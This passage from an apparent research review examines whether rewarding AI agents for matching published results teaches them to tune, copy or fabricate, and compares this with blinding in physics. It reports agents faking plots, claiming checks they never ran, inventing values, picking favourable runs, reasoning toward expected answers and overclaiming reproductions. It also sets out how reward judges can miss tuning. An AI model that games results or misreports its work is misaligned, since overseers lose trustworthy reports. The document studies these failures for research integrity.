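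When the agents got these questions wrong, they had typically answered with numbers from the paper. They had copied these numbers, since without data they had no analysis to tune. Such copying still shows a problem with rewarding a match. SocSci-Repro-Bench marked Claude Code wrong on 11 of the answers it gave after seeing the paper. A reward based on matching the published numbers would have fully rewarded any of the 11 that Claude Code had copied correctly, and given nothing for its 19 correct reports of missing data.

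On the 211 questions that remain without the ten impossible ones, Claude Code's accuracy rose from about 93% to 96% with the paper and was 95% with the added request. Codex went from 60% to 64% with the paper and to 75% with the request as well. Much of Codex's improvement came from getting the code to run more often. At first it gave no answer to 17.8% of all the questions because it couldn't run the code, but with the paper and the request this fell to 0.5%. The team suggests that the request made Codex keep working through errors that had stopped it before.

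Copying could also have contributed to these gains, because the published number is always the right answer on the reproducible questions. But it probably doesn't explain all of Codex's gain. Between the first condition and the last, Codex's unanswered questions fell by 17.3 percentage points, while its right answers rose by 12 points and its wrong answers by about 5. If Codex had copied the additional answers from the paper, nearly all of them should have been right.

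A second study found something closer to tuning. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked newer versions of both agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper on immigration and support for social policy. With a description of the methods but no code, Codex got 1.1% of them exactly right, counting the odds ratio, the z-score and the stars that mark statistical significance. When it could also see the published table, it got 39.4% right. Claude Code averaged below 1% with or without the table.

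Codex's average combines runs that matched almost the whole table with runs that matched almost none of it. The team thinks the successful runs had worked out which estimation routine and rounding the original software used. The table prints two stars beside one coefficient whose z-score warrants only one. No reproduction repeated this misprint, which makes wholesale copying less likely.

If Codex used the table to find the missing steps, it was tuning, because it changed its analysis when the numbers didn't match. It may also have found what the original researchers did. The paper left out several choices that affect the results, such as how to treat one code for a missing income, and human researchers who reproduce a paper often work backwards from its tables too. Dozens of coefficients are very unlikely to agree to three decimal places by accident, but an accidental match is much more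 likely with a single number, as in the worked example.

### Agents that forced a result unasked

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, described tuning by an agent in an account that Anthropic published in March 2026. Using only text prompts, he had supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation about collisions between electrons and positrons. The aim was to predict part of a curve where the standard approximations break down. Claude compared its formulas with simulated collisions, and after three days it had a professional-looking draft whose plots matched expectations.

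When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the errors that caused the mismatch. He later asked for a plot with an uncertainty band that included three kinds of variation. Claude left out one kind as too large and then altered the curve because it wasn't smooth enough, and Schwartz calls this faking.

Other habits he noticed resemble the way Galison's experimenters stopped looking. Claude would find one error and stop, so he had to keep asking it to check again until it found nothing new. It said it had verified results when it hadn't, and if he pressed it long enough, it gave the answer he seemed to want. The formula the whole paper depended on was also wrong, because Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it.

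After about a week of corrections, the final plot looked similar to the faked one. Schwartz could trust the final plot only because he had checked the steps behind it. His account covers one project with a model that is now a year old, and he doesn't say how often the tuning happened. Claude was also matching a simulation and the kind of plot a physicist would hope to see, with no published target or score. But the account supports the assumption that a model sometimes tunes when nobody has rewarded it for a match.

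Falck and colleagues give another example from Codex, an agent they compared with Faraday that had not had Faraday's training. Codex tried to reproduce a figure in which a small neural network learns to produce regular pulses. It used starting values and extra training objectives to steer the network towards the expected behaviour, then picked a saved version that showed the right result. The original figure was hidden, but the rest of the paper made clear what it should show. The team chose its examples from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest, so the examples don't indicate how common this is.

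Agents have sometimes invented the result. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes two reproduction runs in which agents couldn't finish training a model and reported plausible values they had never computed. In a third run, an agent reported the same accuracy for every configuration. A blinded judge caught all three.

Agents also select among repeated attempts when the goal is a high score. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarises a case study by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew about it. Once Owen removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. An agent seeking a match could do the same but keep the result closest to the target.

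### Expectations from the model and from the prompt

The closest parallel to unequal scrutiny comes from an experiment with no target number. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents 20,000 invented health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The data stayed the same, but Yang labelled the exposure as alcohol in some runs and as COVID-19 vaccination in others. Asked separately beforehand, all four models had rated alcohol as the more likely cause.

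The exposure in these records was harmful, and an analysis that adjusted for people's characteristics and health before the exposure would show this. Follow-up visits and medication came after the exposure, and adjusting for them too made the harm look smaller. Yang counted how many commands each agent ran after first fitting the correct analysis, and how often the agent's final preferred analysis included the later variables.

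| Agent | Further commands, alcohol | Further commands, vaccine | Preferred the wrong analysis, alcohol | Preferred the wrong analysis, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 6% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.0 | 19.2 | 0% | 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 40% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 0% |

Claude and GLM soon stopped analyzing the data when they found that alcohol was harmful, but when the same numbers showed that a vaccine was harmful, they kept going and usually ended with an analysis that showed less harm. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost the same whether the data was labeled alcohol or vaccine.

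An agent might have a good reason to treat follow-up visits differently after a vaccination than after drinking, so Yang tested this with a second set of records in which the exposure did nothing and the wrong adjustment created a false harm. An agent with a fixed view about follow-up visits should have treated the two labels as it had before. Instead, three of the four now searched longer when the label was alcohol, though Claude averaged only 1.65 commands for alcohol and 1.52 for the vaccine. GLM preferred the wrong analysis in 20% of the alcohol runs and Gemini in 12%, but neither did so in any vaccine run. Claude never preferred it under either label.

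Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, which seems fair because some of the differences in the second set are small. Double-checking a surprising claim about a vaccine is sensible, but the agents checked surprising results more than expected ones, and some then replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. When Yang gave clearer instructions, specifying which effect to estimate and pointing out which variables came after the exposure, the gap between GLM's conclusions for alcohol and for the vaccine fell from 88 percentage points to 54.

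A researcher can also supply the expectation in the prompt. Miao and colleagues gave agents a short paragraph describing a belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent worked through ten rounds of ten specifications, could see its earlier results, and finally chose one specification to report. Among the analyses that passed a review for major errors, the average estimated effect differed by 0.020 between agents given opposite beliefs about immigration. Human research teams with opposite views had differed by 0.028 on the same question. When the experimenters scrambled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship, a gap of 0.008 remained.

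The gap was close to zero in the first round. It widened as the agents saw results and decided what to try next, and again when they chose a specification to report. For example, two agents got nearly the same negative estimate from a basic model. In their notes, the agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and switched to a model that would control for them.

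The second Alizadeh study used the same question and survey, but telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support barely changed their average estimates. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3, but these differences could easily be chance.

The two studies differ in ways that may explain this. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs and made each agent choose one result from 100. The other team compared a belief with no belief and averaged all of an agent's estimates. The agents also ran on different models. If the effect of a belief depends on repeated attempts and a final choice, as the growing gap suggests, averaging would hide much of it. A reward for one matching number would encourage agents to make repeated attempts and choose among them.

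Alizadeh and colleagues also explicitly asked the agents to select results that agreed with the hypothesis. Claude Code then favoured the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. The share of its estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change within the margin of error, so most of the shift was in its conclusions. In 12 of the runs, it wrote a plan with no rule for what would count as support, and at least 10 of those runs favoured the hypothesis. Codex's favourable verdicts rose only from 3 to 5. This is strong evidence that a prompt can bias an agent's conclusions, but weaker evidence that it will bias the numbers, which a reproduction reward would be based on.

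A clear problem in the data can also limit the effect of a prompt. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of invented studies and varied how they asked it to interpret them. When they asked for brutal criticism, the model doubted a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses. But when the summary showed that a confounding variable explained the apparent result, none of 120 responses got the conclusion wrong, however they asked.

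These differences are not a general ranking of how trustworthy the models are, because the effect of an expectation on an agent seems to depend on the task as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was the steadiest agent in Yang's experiment, but *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a confirmation-bias effect of 42 percentage points for it. For Claude Opus 5, a later model than the Claude that Yang tested, the estimate was −2 points and indistinguishable from zero.

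### The missing training experiment

In all of these experiments on expectation, researchers changed what the agents saw or were told. They didn't train the agents by rewarding them for matching a published number. The results support the assumption that agents sometimes copy, tune or stop checking too early, but they don't measure how much more often this would happen after such training. The incentive argument predicts an increase, but not its size or whether the habit would carry over to other work.

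Some agents also report disappointing results without being pushed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which the investigators read the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed. They found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented data to make their results look better. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was a similar fault. These agents had no published number to match, so their behaviour doesn't contradict the incentive argument, but it counts against the idea that agents will always produce whatever result looks most welcome.

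To test this view directly, experimenters could secretly change some of the published numbers in a set of papers by known amounts. They would train two copies of one model on those papers, one with a reward for getting close to the printed number and the other with a reward that ignored it. Both copies would then work on new papers, some of them also altered, and the experimenters would count how often each reported the false value. Some numbers have to be altered because an honest result and a tuned one can be the same when the printed number is correct. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Faraday's training comes closest, but it rewarded more than matching, so it can't show what a reward for matching alone would do.

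## The view that reproduction can be rewarded without teaching agents to tune

Developers can base an agent's reward on how it reached a result as well as on whether the result matches the published one. The argument that agents rewarded for a match will tune until they get one assumes that the reward depends only on the final number. A teacher marking a chemistry practical can read the student's notebook as well as the answer, and take marks off a student who reached the textbook value by leaving out readings. Developers can have a much fuller record of an agent's work than any student's notebook provides, because they can keep every command it ran and every file it wrote. If the reward depends on that whole record, training on published papers could teach an agent to do experiments properly.

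Falck and colleagues also argue that an agent can exploit a scoring rule fixed in advance, whereas a judge that reads the whole attempt afterwards can catch tricks nobody foresaw. They add that papers leave out many details, and that an agent learning to fill those gaps sensibly is practising a skill it will need for original research.

Comparing a result with the published one can be good practice. Salunkhe and colleagues found that the most common mistake in RECLAIM, in 63 of 400 runs, was to rebuild a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that succeeded in rebuilding a method checked the new part against a quantity in the paper before running the full experiment. The mistake of the physicists in Feynman's story was to check their results less when they agreed with Millikan's, not to compare the two.

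### How Replica scores an attempt

Falck and colleagues trained Faraday on their Replica task set, which has 310 tasks drawn from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. The 242 training tasks use machine-learning papers, and the 68 held-out tasks use papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as chemistry and weather forecasting.

To make a task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finds a results figure and its caption, draws a box around the figure and deletes the figure from the PDF. The agent gets the rest of the paper, the caption, internet access, an hour, and a seventh of a data-centre graphics chip. It has to run the experiment and draw the missing figure. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing power than this, so the agent is instructed to run the most faithful smaller version that fits these limits.

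Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task without access to the original figure, so that the rubric describes the paper's claim instead of exact values. The agent never sees the rubric. The judge, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, has ten minutes to examine each attempt. It has access to the original figure, the agent's code and its change history, and the full record of the run, and it can rerun the code.

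The judge gives five scores between 0 and 1. They cover how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well the results support the paper's claim, whether the code carries out the experiment described, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it followed the rules without cheating. The reward is the average of the five.

In the later stages of training, the team averaged three judgements of each attempt to reduce noise. The judge also divided the credit for an attempt among the agent's steps, so that training changed the most important steps most. If an attempt did well overall but included one dishonest step, the judge could give that step very little credit, but it couldn't punish the step while rewarding the rest, because all the credit came from a single overall result.

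Faraday is a fairly small language model, with 27 billion parameters. It plans the experiments and hands the programming to Codex, which runs a far larger model.

### What Faraday learned

The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out ones. If the three were equally good, each would come first about a third of the time. On the held-out tasks, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. The held-out results are better evidence because Faraday was trained on the other tasks.

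The team then read the attempts in which Faraday's lead was largest. One task came from a paper about coding agents that improve themselves, with a figure showing whether the improvements carry over to other models. Faraday ran the search for improvements and transferred the best agent it found. The competing attempt hard-coded an agent that such a search might have discovered, so it never tested the search. Another task came from Voyager, a system that learns skills by exploring a game and then uses them on new problems. Claude wrote the skill library by hand, including some skills that solved the test problems.

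The most telling case is the pulse-producing network. Codex, working alone, steered it towards the expected result and then picked a favourable checkpoint (a version saved partway through training). Faraday used the same programming model and also failed to train the network at first. Its Codex tool began to build the network by hand, a shortcut that might have produced the right picture, but Faraday stopped it and worked out a training procedure that succeeded.

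On the training tasks, Faraday beat Claude on three of the five scores, for thoroughness of experiments, support for the claim and resemblance to the original figure. It only matched Claude on integrity and faithfulness to the paper's method. So a reward that included resemblance didn't make Faraday visibly less honest, or more honest, than Claude, which didn't have this training.

Falck and colleagues also tried to improve Codex by having Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its prompt over 24 rounds, using Codex's attempts and the judge's feedback. The final prompt includes the warning that "an honest miss scores far better than a manufactured match" and an instruction not to choose a random seed or a stopping point because it recovers the expected result. This suggests that the judge marked down tuning when it detected it. But the warning is Claude's advice to another model, not a measurement, and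 Codex's scores barely rose.

### How reliable the judge is

To test the judge, the team asked 19 people who had a PhD or were working towards one to rank six attempts at the same figure. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

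| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The judge and a human | 0.19 | About 60% |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
| The judge and itself, on a second reading | 0.66 | 83% |

The judge's agreement with humans is weak, since tossing a coin would match the human order on 50% of pairs. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because the humans didn't agree closely with each other. The team also chose ten tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be better.

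The judge's repeated judgements agree with each other much more than with people's. Consistency makes training stable, but a consistent judge can still be wrong in the same direction every time, and averaging three judgements won't remove that error. Training will then push the agent towards whatever the judge overrates. The judge is also the same model that writes Faraday's code, so the two may miss the same errors.

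Because Faraday trained against this judge, some of its lead could come from learning what the judge scores highly. In a second study, which partly addresses this concern, eleven experts ranked 41 sets of three attempts, one from each agent, without knowing which agent had produced which. They put Faraday first in 29 sets. But the team had picked cases in which the judge put Faraday well ahead, so the result supports the judge's clearest verdicts and, as Falck and colleagues point out, doesn't establish which agent people prefer on average. Both studies measured overall quality, so they don't show how often the judge misses a tuned result.

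### When an honest result disagrees with the paper

Scoring agents on their conduct doesn't automatically reward honesty. Suppose one agent runs the experiment faithfully, gets a result that contradicts the paper and reports it, while another tunes its experiment until its result matches the paper's. The following scores are invented to illustrate the problem.

| Score | Honest disagreement | Tuned match that the judge notices | Tuned match that the judge misses |
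|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the figure | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Support for the claim | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faithful implementation | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Use of computing budget | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Even when the judge notices the tuning and gives no marks for integrity, the two agents tie. If the judge notices with probability p, tuning earns on average

0.6p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1 − 0.4p,

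which is more than 0.6 unless the judge notices every time. Training would therefore favour tuning here.

Small changes to the scoring can reverse this. If the honest agent gets full marks for the claim because it reported the disagreement clearly, its average rises to 0.8, and tuning earns less whenever the judge notices it more than half the time. If the whole reward drops to zero when the judge finds cheating, tuning earns 1 − p, which is less than the honest agent's original 0.6 when p is above 0.4. Faraday's instructions include a warning that fabricated, simulated or hard-coded results will score zero, but this doesn't cover an agent that adjusts a real experiment until it matches.

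Falck and colleagues print three of their rubrics, chosen at random. Under all three, the judge looks for an honest note when the results diverge from the paper's, so a real disagreement would often score higher than the zero for the claim in the table. But two of the rubrics give full marks only if the paper's main pattern still appears, and the third gives full marks for a divergent result if the smaller scale of the experiment caused it. None gives full marks to an agent that concludes the paper is wrong.

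One of these rubrics, for a paper about language models that forget old facts when they learn new ones, rewards something close to tuning. Under experimental effort, it gives full marks to an agent that sees no forgetting and then adjusts the experiment, for example by raising the learning rate, training for longer or fixing the way it divided the test data. The rubric doesn't distinguish between correcting an error in the test data and raising the learning rate until the expected curve appears. Raising the learning rate may only force the expected result, although in a scaled-down experiment it could also be a sensible way to reach the conditions the paper studied.

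### Were any of the papers wrong?

Falck and colleagues don't identify any of the 100 papers as wrong. They chose well-regarded, highly cited work and say this has kept them "fairly insulated" from results that don't replicate. The papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences could supply about 36,000 tasks a year. The team says that using them would require judges that can recognise when a result doesn't replicate, and agents that test for this and report it honestly. Faraday has therefore had little practice with the most important case, a published result that doesn't replicate.

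Faraday must have had some practice with honest failures to reproduce a result, though. An agent with an hour and a seventh of a chip can run a faithful experiment and still miss a correct result because the experiment was too small. In those cases Faraday could have gained by tuning, much as it could when the paper was wrong. The team also reports that Faraday sometimes failed to reproduce results there was every reason to trust, and warns readers not to count its failures against the original papers.

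The closest example of a wrong target comes from a small test the team designed for another purpose. The team wanted to see whether Faraday could handle research that doesn't exist, so it had Claude Opus 4.8 invent 20 variants of figures from ten papers. Ten kept the original claim but moved it to different data. The other ten changed the claim, usually by reversing it, with the paper's text, the caption and the figure shown to the judge changed to match. For example, the paper that introduced Adam, a common method for training neural networks, found that leaving out a correction step made training unstable at some settings. In the variant, training goes just as well without that step.

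Faraday outscored Codex on 19 of the 20. Falck and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Faraday can also innovate, and caution that they never validated the judge on invented papers. The scores don't show whether Faraday tuned its experiments to match the altered claims. An honest experiment on Adam should find the instability and disagree with the altered paper. Faraday may have scored well because it ran a careful experiment and reported the disagreement, or because it found settings that produced the false result. Someone could check by reading the attempts at the ten tasks with changed claims and counting how often each agent's figure showed the altered result.

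### What the agent already knows

Deleting the figure usually leaves its result in the paper, because the text describes what the figure showed. Replica's rules let an agent use the rest of the paper to check and improve its plot, provided that the plot comes from real experiments. An agent that follows these rules could use the paper to find a genuine bug, or could keep changing settings until the plot agreed with the text.

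The models have also probably seen many of these papers in training, including the figures. Falck and colleagues are sure that some are in the training data but don't regard this as a problem, because they are studying the unrecorded work that produced the figures, which no model has seen. This addresses copying better than tuning, since an agent that remembers the shape of a curve still has to run an experiment but knows what result to tune toward. Every agent scored lower on newer papers, as would be expected if memory helped. The team suggests that models have read less about newer papers and that newer experiments are harder to scale down.

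Agents could also find the answer online. They may use the internet, but they may not download the original paper or use existing code written for it. The team relies on the judge to catch violations in the record of the run. Removing the figure makes this easier, because an agent has to download the original plot to see it, and the download leaves a trace.

### Marking the evidence, or paying for either answer

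Salunkhe and colleagues test honesty more strictly in RECLAIM. They choose one result from each paper, taken from the cheapest experiment that still supports the central claim, and fix the target number and tolerance before any agent starts. Claude Sonnet 5 then audits each run and scores it from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a reproduction. It treats the agent's report as a set of unproven claims, traces every number to the run that produced it, and compares the experiment with the one in the paper. If the records don't settle a question, it recomputes the result from the saved outputs.

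An agent that copies a number from the paper or writes it into the code scores zero overall, whereas under Replica's average it could make up the lost points elsewhere. Human graders scored 396 runs without seeing the auditor's marks, and they mostly agreed with the auditor about which runs were reproductions. The F1 score, which combines the share of the auditor's passes that the humans also passed with the share of the humans' passes that the auditor found, was 0.82 out of 1.

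Agents claimed 128 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overclaimed, reporting 43 when the auditor found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underclaimed, reporting 19 when the auditor found 27. A reward based on agents' own reports would have favoured overconfidence.

Using this audit as a training reward would remove most of the benefit of copying. But the 76 faithful runs that missed the tolerance still didn't count as reproductions, and a result that an agent brought within the tolerance by making extra real runs might count. The auditor accepts any faithful way of reaching the number and has to judge from the records whether the agent's work was faithful.

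Another option is to reward agents equally for verifying or falsifying a claim. In the public challenge to reproduce ICML conference papers, contestants earned the same number of points for either result. Hugging Face's guide for participating agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, told them to record the exact commands and output for each claim and to label small-scale substitutes as "toy". According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the challenge's automated judge treated each agent's verdict on its own work as untrusted, and the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification.

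Rewarding matches and disagreements equally removes the reason to force a match, but it can make disagreement attractive when disagreement takes less work. *Falsification logbook*, one of the challenge entries, marks all six claims of a paper on language-model reasoning as false by checking the paper's arithmetic against its own tables. For example, it compares a stated drop of 45% with a drop of about 35% in the paper's data. The check took a few seconds and involved no experiment with a model. Finding a wrong percentage is useful, but it doesn't test whether the underlying result would appear again. Independent teams also reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers in the challenge, according to Abid, so a falsification needs as much checking as a match.

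### Agents that gave up their best claims

Some agents report unwelcome results without a special reward. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents gave up marketable claims and reported negative results. The investigators had given Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in a negative finding. Many of the investigators' collaborators had expected worse. Before seeing any results, 7 of 11 predicted that the agents would try analyses until one looked good or report only the favourable ones, and 4 expected them to misreport an experiment or lie about its success.

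The agents did have a score to improve, since their goal was a paper good enough for a leading conference and AI reviewers graded their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, yet the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This is good evidence that pressure from an evaluator doesn't always make an agent exaggerate.

Some of the honesty came from checking. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. This supports the idea that developers can get better conduct by asking for it and checking for it. In one project, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the negative finding, so the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The correction was right, but it doesn't show whether the agent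 also checks results that don't surprise it.

The human reviewers were less impressed, and both papers' original authors rejected the agents' work. One of them, David Africa, wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". The agents had abandoned promising ideas after small tests and used less than half of their model budget. Reporting a weak experiment honestly is better than claiming a false success, but it isn't the careful practice that a conduct reward is supposed to teach.

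These agents also had no published number to match, and nobody was training them on the reviewers' scores. The investigators required a paper and did not let the agents abstain, so a negative result was an acceptable way to finish. An agent rewarded for reproducing a paper can receive a lower score for honestly reporting a negative result.

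## Does hiding the published number remove the pull?

Unequal scrutiny and tuning both depend on a physicist or an agent seeing that a result is far from the published number, which gives them a reason to change something. Blinding prevents this comparison by hiding one of the two numbers until the analysis is fixed. Physicists usually know the published value already, so they hide their own result. Researchers who test AI agents mostly hide the published value instead, from an agent that can see everything it calculates.

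### How a secret offset works

Suppose an experiment would give the value m, and the published value is a. A colleague picks a secret number s and adds it to the data early on, so that every calculation gives m + s. The physicists can still see how far this is from a, but the distance is

(m + s) − a = (m − a) + s.

If s could lie anywhere in a range much wider than any likely disagreement, they can infer almost nothing about m − a from the distance, however well known a is. They subtract s only after they have made all their corrections and agreed that the analysis is final.

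A small offset would not work. If the physicists knew that s was at most 0.01% and their displayed result was 0.05% above the published value, they would know the real result was at least 0.04% above it. The offset also has to leave the team's own checks intact. When it shifts every run by the same amount, the team can still compare one week's runs with the next and notice if an instrument is drifting.

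In the earlier example of laboratories with two hidden faults, those that checked only surprising results published an average 0.35% above Millikan's value, although the true value was 0.6% above it. Suppose instead that an offset hides each result and that every laboratory stops after finding one fault. The other fault is equally likely to raise or lower the result, so half the laboratories publish a value 1.1% above Millikan's and half publish one 0.1% above. The average is the correct 0.6%, but every result is wrong by 0.5%. In the earlier example, half of the laboratories published the correct value. Blinding removes the bias towards the published value, but it doesn't reveal faults, and it prevents laboratories from noticing a surprising result that would have prompted them to look for one.

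Gilchrist and Rapp measured viscosity for Millikan without knowing each other's results, so neither could steer towards the other's value. This protection was only partial, because both could still have steered towards older published values.

### Fairbank's fractional charges

Physicists have used an offset to test a result they already had. Jeng describes how William Fairbank and his collaborators searched for free quarks. Quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons, and their charges are one third or two thirds of the electron's. Nobody had found one on its own. Fairbank's group measured the charges on several niobium spheres and got −0.343 ± 0.011, 0.001 ± 0.033 and +0.328 ± 0.007, in units of the electron's charge. The first and last are within one standard deviation of −1/3 and +1/3.

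Other experimenters looked for free quarks and found none. Calculating charges from Fairbank's raw data was long and complex, so expectation could influence the result. The group therefore added a random offset to the original data and recalculated the charges without knowing its value. After they removed the offset, the charges were +0.189 ± 0.02 and +0.253 ± 0.02. These are about 7σ and 4σ below one third and fit neither the quark model nor any other major theory.

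The offset didn't change what happened to the spheres, so a fixed analysis procedure would have given the same charges as before. The new values therefore suggest that choices made during the analysis could shift a charge by several times its stated uncertainty, and that when the group could see the answer, it made choices that led to one third. Jeng doesn't identify the choices.

The blind values were probably wrong too. Ordinary matter carries whole multiples of the electron's charge, and both results are more than nine σ from zero, so some systematic error must have remained. A physicist who expected zero might have kept correcting until the charges came out as zero. Fairbank's expectation came from a theory, so this case is evidence about expectations in general, not about the pull of another laboratory's number.

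### The gravitational constant in an envelope

A recent experiment tested blinding while physicists tried to repeat a published measurement of the gravitational constant, G, which sets the strength of gravity. Two masses m₁ and m₂ a distance r apart attract each other with a force Gm₁m₂/r². This force is tiny between objects that fit in a laboratory, and G is the least precisely known of the fundamental constants. CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for these constants, gives 6.67430 ± 0.00015, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², based on 16 measurements. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, estimates that the measurements' stated errors would have to be about 3.5 times larger to account for the scatter among them.

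The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, had measured G twice, with two balances. Its first value was 6.67559 ± 0.00027, according to *Precision measurement of the Newtonian gravitational constant*. The second, published in 2013, agreed with it, and both were well above the values most other laboratories had found. Two results from one group can agree because they are right, because the balances share a fault, or because the group anchored the second to the first. In 2016 the bureau shipped the second balance to NIST in Maryland, where Stephan Schlamminger's team set out to repeat the measurement.

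The balance has four metal cylinders on a disc that hangs from a thin strip of copper-beryllium, with four heavier cylinders on a carousel around them. Gravity between the two sets twists the strip. In free mode the physicists measure how far the disc turns. In servo mode they apply voltages to hold it still and calculate the twisting force, or torque, from those voltages. Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* describes how the team replaced the disc, rewrote the control software and repeated the work with sapphire cylinders as well as copper ones.

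Schlamminger knew the French value and hoped to reproduce it. He told Lea (2026), in an interview for *'One of the great unresolved embarrassments of physics'*, that the danger was "intellectual phase locking", in which a physicist compares each result with the literature and subconsciously stops when they agree. So he asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to scramble the data. NIST reports that Abbott subtracted a secret number from the measured weights of some of the masses and sealed it in an envelope. Because the force is proportional to each mass, a false weight shifts the calculated G by a corresponding amount.

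Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022, but realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. A little gas remains even in a vacuum chamber, and a slight difference in temperature across the chamber makes that gas push on the balance. He postponed the opening and kept working. He could not know whether the correction would bring his result closer to the French one, so agreement could not have influenced his decision.

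He opened the envelope on 11 July 2024, in front of a conference in Colorado. He had worked out beforehand that the secret number needed to be fairly large and negative to give the result he expected. It was, but it was too large, and his G came out well below the French value. Knowing which offset would produce a match had not helped him, because he didn't know which one Abbott had chosen.

### What changed after the envelope

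The team spent almost two more years on the analysis before publishing in *Metrologia* in April 2026. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the paper's value as 6.67387 ± 0.00038. This is 0.0235% below the French result according to NIST, and 0.025% below it according to Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over "big G"* (2026). Both gaps are more than four times the new uncertainty. The new value is only about one σ from CODATA's recommendation when the two uncertainties are combined.

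The main change after the opening was to the uncertainty. Schlamminger showed a preliminary uncertainty of 24.1 parts per million at the 2024 conference, according to *Activities of Working Group 13 "Newtonian Constant of Gravitation, G"* (Rothleitner and Schlamminger, 2025), but the published figure is 57 parts per million. NIST's website also has a different abstract for *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026), which gives a value of 6.67366 ± 0.00020, 0.0281% below the French result. This abstract looks like an earlier version. If it is, the value later moved about a ninth of the way towards the French result, and the uncertainty almost doubled.

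The team attributes the larger uncertainty to "a more complete accounting of systematic limits". This includes what it calls dark uncertainty, an allowance for disagreement among its own results that known errors don't explain. Kumar lists those results.

| Masses and mode | G (10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²) | Uncertainty (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper, servo | 6.673642 | 23.2 |
| Copper, free | 6.674021 | 30.3 |
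| Sapphire, servo | 6.672637 | 37.5 |
| Sapphire, free | 6.673636 | 93.9 |

The highest and lowest values in the table differ by 0.021%, which is nearly as large as the gap with the French result, although NIST's announcement calls the copper and sapphire results virtually identical. Kumar calculates that the four values scatter about 2.9 times more than their stated errors allow.

A suspicious reader could object that the team enlarged its error bar after learning that its result disagreed with the French value. The change reduced the gap from about nine times NIST's uncertainty alone to about four times. The stated reason, the scatter among the team's own results, is a good one because that scatter doesn't depend on the French value. But if the envelope had revealed a match, the team might not have spent two more years looking. To rule this out, a team would have to fix both its value and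 its error bar before opening the envelope, and report any later changes separately.

At least one fault remained despite the blinding. Kumar finds that the free mode gave a torque about 1.9 piconewton-metres larger than the servo mode in four comparisons, three with copper masses and one with sapphire. A constant stray torque fits these results much better than an error in the scale of the measurement, which should have produced a smaller difference with sapphire because the gravitational torque was less than half as strong.

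The French team may have missed faults as well. Schlamminger told The Debrief, for *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade*, that the French error estimate left out the gas effect, though he thought it unlikely to explain the whole gap. Nobody knows whether his team would have matched the French value without the envelope, because no second team did the same work unblinded. Still, his team wanted a particular number, worked towards it for years with the original instrument, and published a different one.

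### Taking the names off the papers

A paper's title may be enough to reveal the published result to an agent. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with CORE-Bench, an older benchmark built from CodeOcean, a website where authors deposit their code with the software it needs. They gave Claude Code and Codex the 54 tasks from its 28 social science papers. Both agents scored 100% on the original version, which shows each paper's title, authors' names and identification number. When the team removed these details, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%.

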